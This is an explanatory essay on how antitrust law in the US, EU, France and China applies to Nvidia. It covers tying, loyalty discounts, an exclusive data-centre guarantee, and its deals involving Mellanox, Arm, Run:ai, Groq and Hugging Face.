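Antitrust law bans exclusionary conduct and harmful mergers regardless of how a company became dominant. A natural monopolist might block a rival whose new technology would have ended its cost advantage, and the owner of a popular software platform might buy the start-up most likely to replace that platform. An authority can therefore challenge exclusionary conduct or a harmful merger by Nvidia without first deciding whether scale or software lock-in explains the company's position.

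### What the law forbids

The US Sherman Act prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but not by winning customers with a better product. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging monopoly prices is not illegal in itself, because the prospect of high profits encourages companies to take risks. Nvidia's size and 75% gross margin are therefore not illegal in themselves.

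European Union law also forbids a dominant company from charging "unfair" prices. Since the *United Brands* case of 1978, an authority has had to show that the price is far above cost and that it is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. In 2021 the drug company Aspen agreed to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by about 73% after the European Commission found that they exceeded its costs by almost 300% on average.

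In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was about 2.7 times its costs, counting a 10% return on an assumed $200 billion of capital as a cost. The ratio was almost four in the European case over Aspen's drug prices. But Aspen's medicines had been off patent for 50 years, while Nvidia replaces its chips every year or two and cannot make enough of them. A European case against Nvidia's prices would be possible but hard to win.

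How the market is defined matters more in America than in Europe. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Nvidia had 93% of late-2025 shipments counting only its own chips and AMD's, but 66% counting Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's as well. European courts normally presume that a company with a lasting share of 50% is dominant.

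The US Clayton Act lets the government stop a deal that may substantially lessen competition, even if there is no monopoly. Companies must report most large deals and wait before completing them.

| Matter | Suspected harm | Explanation it relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inquiry into sales | Pressure on buyers, tying | Exclusionary conduct | Open |
| French case | Allegations not public | Probably lock-in and exclusionary conduct | Near its end in July 2026 |
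| China, Mellanox conditions | Broken supply promises | None of the four | Preliminary finding in 2025 |
| Mellanox | Tying chips to networking | Exclusionary conduct | Completed in 2020 |
| Arm | Rivals lose access to designs | Exclusionary conduct | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Run:ai | Software that favours Nvidia's chips | Software lock-in | Completed in 2024 |
| Groq | Loss of an independent rival | Exclusionary conduct | Signed in 2025; under US inquiry |
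| Hugging Face | Control over how AI models reach users | Software lock-in | Under US inquiry; not yet completed |

### How Nvidia sells its chips

The Justice Department took the lead on Nvidia in June 2024, when it and the Federal Trade Commission divided their work on AI companies. The investigation covers Nvidia's deals, stakes in other firms and sales practices, including whether Nvidia pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The investigation was still under way in late October 2026.

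One suspicion is tying, which means making customers buy one product to get another. Press reports in 2024 said investigators were asking whether Nvidia pushed cloud companies to buy several of its products together, and whether it charged customers more for networking equipment if they bought AMD's or Intel's chips. Tying is hard to distinguish from good engineering in a Vera Rubin rack, where Nvidia designed the chips and switches to work together. An authority could ask whether customers can buy the same GPUs without Nvidia's networking equipment, and at what price.

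Another concern is discriminatory supply. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that potential customers kept their meetings with him secret because they feared Nvidia would deliver their chips late. Jensen Huang said that month that Nvidia tried to allocate its chips fairly. As a competitor, Ross had a reason to complain. He has since joined Nvidia, which may make him a less willing witness.

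Delivery records would be better evidence. An authority could compare customers' waiting times for Nvidia's products before and after they ordered from a rival. If their waits grew longer while those of similar customers did not, Nvidia would need to explain the difference.

Nvidia said in 2024 that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. In its May 2026 quarterly report, it told investors that it did not expect government inquiries to cause it material harm. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that weaknesses in Nvidia's financial controls have caused it to miss the deadline for its next quarterly filing, which would update its account of its legal risks.

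Neither those weaknesses nor the Justice Department's investigation into alleged chip smuggling is an antitrust matter. Nvidia received a subpoena in that investigation, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). According to Seyfferth's *Semafor* (2026), a German article on an American news site's reporting, three Justice Department proceedings could involve Nvidia, one of them about antitrust.

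### When a small discount shuts out a rival

Loyalty discounts, which a seller gives to customers who buy most or all of what they need from it, can penalize customers for trying a competitor. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips, and 7,000 of them have to be Nvidia's because the company's code is written in CUDA. Suppose also that Nvidia charges $30,000 a chip but takes 10% off the whole order if the company buys no chips from anyone else.

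Buying all 10,000 chips from Nvidia costs $270 million with the 10% discount. If the company buys only 7,000 from Nvidia, it loses the discount and pays $210 million for them. That leaves $60 million for the other 3,000, so a rival has to charge less than $20,000 each, which is more than 33% below Nvidia's undiscounted price of $30,000.

In general, the rival has to beat a price of

*p* × (1 − *d*/*s*),

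where *p* is Nvidia's full price, *d* is the discount and *s* is the share of the order that the customer could move. The more of its order a customer is locked into, the more powerful the discount becomes.

Authorities often ask whether an equally efficient competitor could match the resulting price without losing money. If each chip costs Nvidia $7,500 to make, a rival with the same costs would still profit at $20,000. Nvidia's discount would fail this test only if it exceeded 22.5%, or 7.5% if the customer could move only a tenth of its order.

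Nvidia's high margin therefore makes a loyalty discount easier to defend, although lock-in makes it harder to defend. The test may also be too lenient on Nvidia in these early years, because even a smaller rival with higher costs can bring prices down. No authority has published evidence that Nvidia offers this kind of discount.

AMD has competed against such discounts before. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for rebates to computer makers that bought all or most of their processors from it. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the Commission had not properly proved its case on the rebates. An authority that suspects Nvidia of offering similar rebates needs detailed figures on costs and on how much of each order customers could realistically move to another supplier.

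### An exclusive site and a portfolio of shares

At least one exclusive arrangement is partly public. In August 2026, Nvidia filed the form of a guarantee for the Ohio site where OpenAI is due to use the first 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantee reserves the premises for Nvidia's computing designs for at least 20 years. In return, Nvidia covers some of the landlord's losses if the tenant defaults. Nvidia's total liability under this and related guarantees can reach $105 billion.

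If the operator replaces its chips every five years, rivals will miss four purchases, including the first. At $40 billion a gigawatt, filling the site once with Vera Rubin would bring Nvidia $170 billion, or a little over a third of a year's revenue at its latest rate. US courts judge exclusive contracts largely by how much of the market they close off and for how long. A contract for one site probably closes off too little to be illegal, since OpenAI can use other chips elsewhere, but many similar contracts could have a serious effect.

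Nvidia could reasonably argue that it receives exclusivity in return for taking a large risk. But the guarantee covers buildings and power, which could also serve other companies' chips. The guarantee ends early if the tenant's credit rating rises far enough. Nvidia withheld part of the exclusivity clause from the published version, so an authority should check whether the exclusivity would end when the guarantee does.

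Nvidia's stakes in other companies raise a related concern, because an investor can fund a company on the condition that it buys the investor's products. Nvidia valued its shares in private companies at $47.9 billion in July 2026, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It had another $47.7 billion in publicly traded companies.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher figure for purchases in the year to January 2026 than these holdings suggest. The figure includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, but the publicly traded shares Nvidia held at the end of that year were worth only $17.7 billion. Much of the $40.6 billion probably went on government and corporate bonds, which give Nvidia no influence over customers.

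An investment by Nvidia does not prove that a customer is tied to it. Anthropic accepted Nvidia's investment and still buys chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. The contracts that accompany each investment matter more than its size, particularly any minimum purchases or limits on using other chips.

### France and dependence on CUDA

The French case began with the raid of September 2023, part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing. The competition authority later opened a separate file on Nvidia. In July 2026 its head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Stan described the investigation as still open in late October.

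The authority's 2024 opinion on generative AI is the best public guide to its thinking. The opinion listed price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contract terms and discrimination as risks among chip suppliers. It described CUDA as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers need. The authority was also concerned that Nvidia would be both a supplier to and a shareholder in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

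These concerns depend on software lock-in giving Nvidia power over its customers. But a supplier commits no offence merely because customers depend on it, so the authority would also have to find that Nvidia abused its power. One possible abuse is the ban on translating compiled CUDA programs. Another is unequal treatment of cloud companies during the shortage, which would be an offence whether or not CUDA locked anyone in.

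If the investigators find a case, they send the company a statement of objections. Nvidia could then reply in writing and at a hearing, and a separate board would decide the case. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, or about $21.6 billion based on Nvidia's revenue of $216 billion for the year to January 2026. A fine near that amount would be highly unusual. In 2020 the authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, then a record, and an appeal court later cut the fine to €372 million.

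### China and the Mellanox conditions

Nvidia agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox for $6.9 billion in 2019. The European Commission examined whether Nvidia might tie its GPUs to Mellanox's equipment or make that equipment work badly with other companies' chips. It cleared the deal without conditions in December 2019.

China's competition authority approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020, on stricter conditions than the European Commission. Nvidia had to keep supplying GPUs and networking products to China on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and could not force customers to buy them together. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's networking revenue was $8.2 billion, more than it had paid for Mellanox. Fast networking is a large part of what makes Nvidia's racks good, so this growth does not prove that the European Commission was wrong.

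In September 2025 the Chinese authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. According to Game Industry Library (2026), a summary of Nvidia's annual report, the finding concerns Nvidia's compliance with American export controls, which led the company to offer weaker products in China. Nvidia says it could face fines and restrictions on its business there. When the finding was announced, the company said it complied with the law in all respects.

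The Chinese case offers little evidence about Nvidia's market power, because American law required the conduct at issue. China also announced it during trade talks with the United States, so it may have wanted leverage in them. Even so, the case shows a risk in approving mergers on the condition that a country's companies get equal access to supply, because another government can make it illegal to meet that condition.

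### Arm and Run:ai

Nvidia's largest attempted acquisition was Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy it for $40 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021. Many of Arm's customers compete with Nvidia, and the FTC argued that Nvidia could limit these rivals' access to new designs and would see confidential plans they shared with Arm.

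The theory of harm in Nvidia's bid for Arm required only that many firms relied on Arm and that Nvidia, as its owner, would have a reason to favour itself. It did not depend on CUDA or on economies of scale in GPUs. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, but British regulators doubted that such a promise would work, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022. Nvidia still makes Arm-based processors under licence, including the CPUs in its Vera Rubin racks, so it did not need to own Arm to get much of the technical benefit.

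The Run:ai deal, reportedly worth $700 million, was far smaller and more closely connected to lock-in. Run:ai's software divides a data centre's GPUs among jobs. If it became essential and worked well only with Nvidia's chips, customers would find it harder to switch to other chips. The European Commission cleared the deal in December 2024 after finding that customers had credible alternatives and that Run:ai was not an important supplier. Nvidia said it would make the software open source.

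Run:ai's European sales were too small to require an EU review, and the Commission examined the deal only because Italy asked it to. Nvidia later challenged that referral in court, even though the Commission had approved the deal. The dispute matters for acquisitions of small software companies, which can be important to competition before they have much revenue.

### The Groq licence

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, whose chips produce AI answers unusually fast, and hired several of its leaders, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Nvidia did not buy the company, and Groq can still license the same technology to others. The Justice Department reportedly opened an inquiry soon afterwards into whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It has sent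 Nvidia a formal request for information.

News reports give different prices for Nvidia's deal with Groq. Yahoo! Finance's *Nvidia buys AI chip startup Groq's assets for $20 billion* gave the figure most outlets used at the time, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, put it at $17 billion. The lower figure matches Nvidia's accounts. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. The $3 billion difference may be future pay for the people Nvidia hired, which companies usually record as wages.

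Nvidia's accounts also contain some evidence against its defence. It recorded only $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. American accounting rules allow new goodwill only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia treated the licence and the hiring as an acquisition for accounting purposes.

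As Stanciuc explains, antitrust law usually treats a deal as a merger only if someone new gains control of the company, and a non-exclusive licence does not give anyone control. But American merger rules also require enforcers to look at the substance of a deal if the parties arranged it to avoid a merger filing. The Justice Department would need evidence of that purpose, perhaps from emails or earlier drafts.

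Investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to unwind the deal. The maximum fine for failing to report a merger is a little over $50,000 a day. A full year of fines would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of what it agreed to pay, which would hardly discourage similar deals.

An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The deal may well have helped customers, since Nvidia now sells a decode chip under the Groq name and can make far more units than Groq could. Any harm would come from losing a rival in inference, where moving software off CUDA is easiest. Groq still exists, but without its founder it is unlikely to compete as strongly as before.

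Savings from avoiding duplicated research would be a weak defence for Nvidia, since several chip designers seem able to survive. Its better argument is that Groq was too small to restrain Nvidia's prices, but most start-ups are too small to do that before they succeed.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models and makes free software for using them. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

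The Justice Department wants to know whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan, citing Reuters. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes this as a separate review alongside the older investigation. Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry but has promised to keep the platform open. It says Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

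The software lock-in explanation matters more to this deal than to any of the others. A developer who downloads a model usually wants code that runs immediately. If that code works first and best on Nvidia's chips, more developers will choose them, and their improvements will attract still more. Nvidia could achieve this without excluding anyone, by fixing bugs quickly on its own chips and slowly on AMD's. It might also learn from download data which companies were preparing to switch.

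If Nvidia's position rested on scale or better chips, owning Hugging Face would add much less to its power. Developers could also respond by moving to another site, because much of Hugging Face's software is open source and the same models can be hosted elsewhere. But a new site would start without the users, discussions and links that make Hugging Face useful.

The Justice Department could try to block the deal or ask for binding promises. Useful promises would require equal access to release plans, automated tests on rivals' chips, and a ban on sharing Hugging Face's data with Nvidia's sales staff. A general promise to stay "open" would be too vague to enforce. These terms resemble parts of an interoperability order, but the government is in a stronger position to negotiate them before the deal closes.

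### Whether rivals' growth makes action unnecessary

Some people would rely on competition rather than antitrust enforcement to reduce Nvidia's dominance. Google now sells TPUs to outsiders, Meta runs models on them, and AMD has large orders from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A lawsuit could take five years or more, and Nvidia's market share might be much smaller by then.

A case against Meta supports this view. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the agency had failed to prove Meta still had a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors. A case against Nvidia that reached court in 2030 could fail in the same way.

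But a dominant company has the most reason to exclude rivals when they start to grow. In the US case against Microsoft, the appeals court held in 2001 that a monopolist can break the law by excluding emerging competitors, even if nobody can prove they would have succeeded. Google's growth also does little to help a small company that can't get TPUs or can't afford to move its software.

Growth among rivals is a good reason not to cap Nvidia's prices or break it up. It is a weaker reason to ignore any penalties Nvidia imposes on customers who buy from them, because a ban would do little harm if Nvidia does not use such penalties. UNN's *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Justice Department was examining Nvidia's business and partnerships, not possible crimes, and that the company had said it would cooperate. The sales inquiry can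 continue while the market develops, but the decision on Hugging Face should come before the deal closes, because separating the two companies afterward would be much harder.
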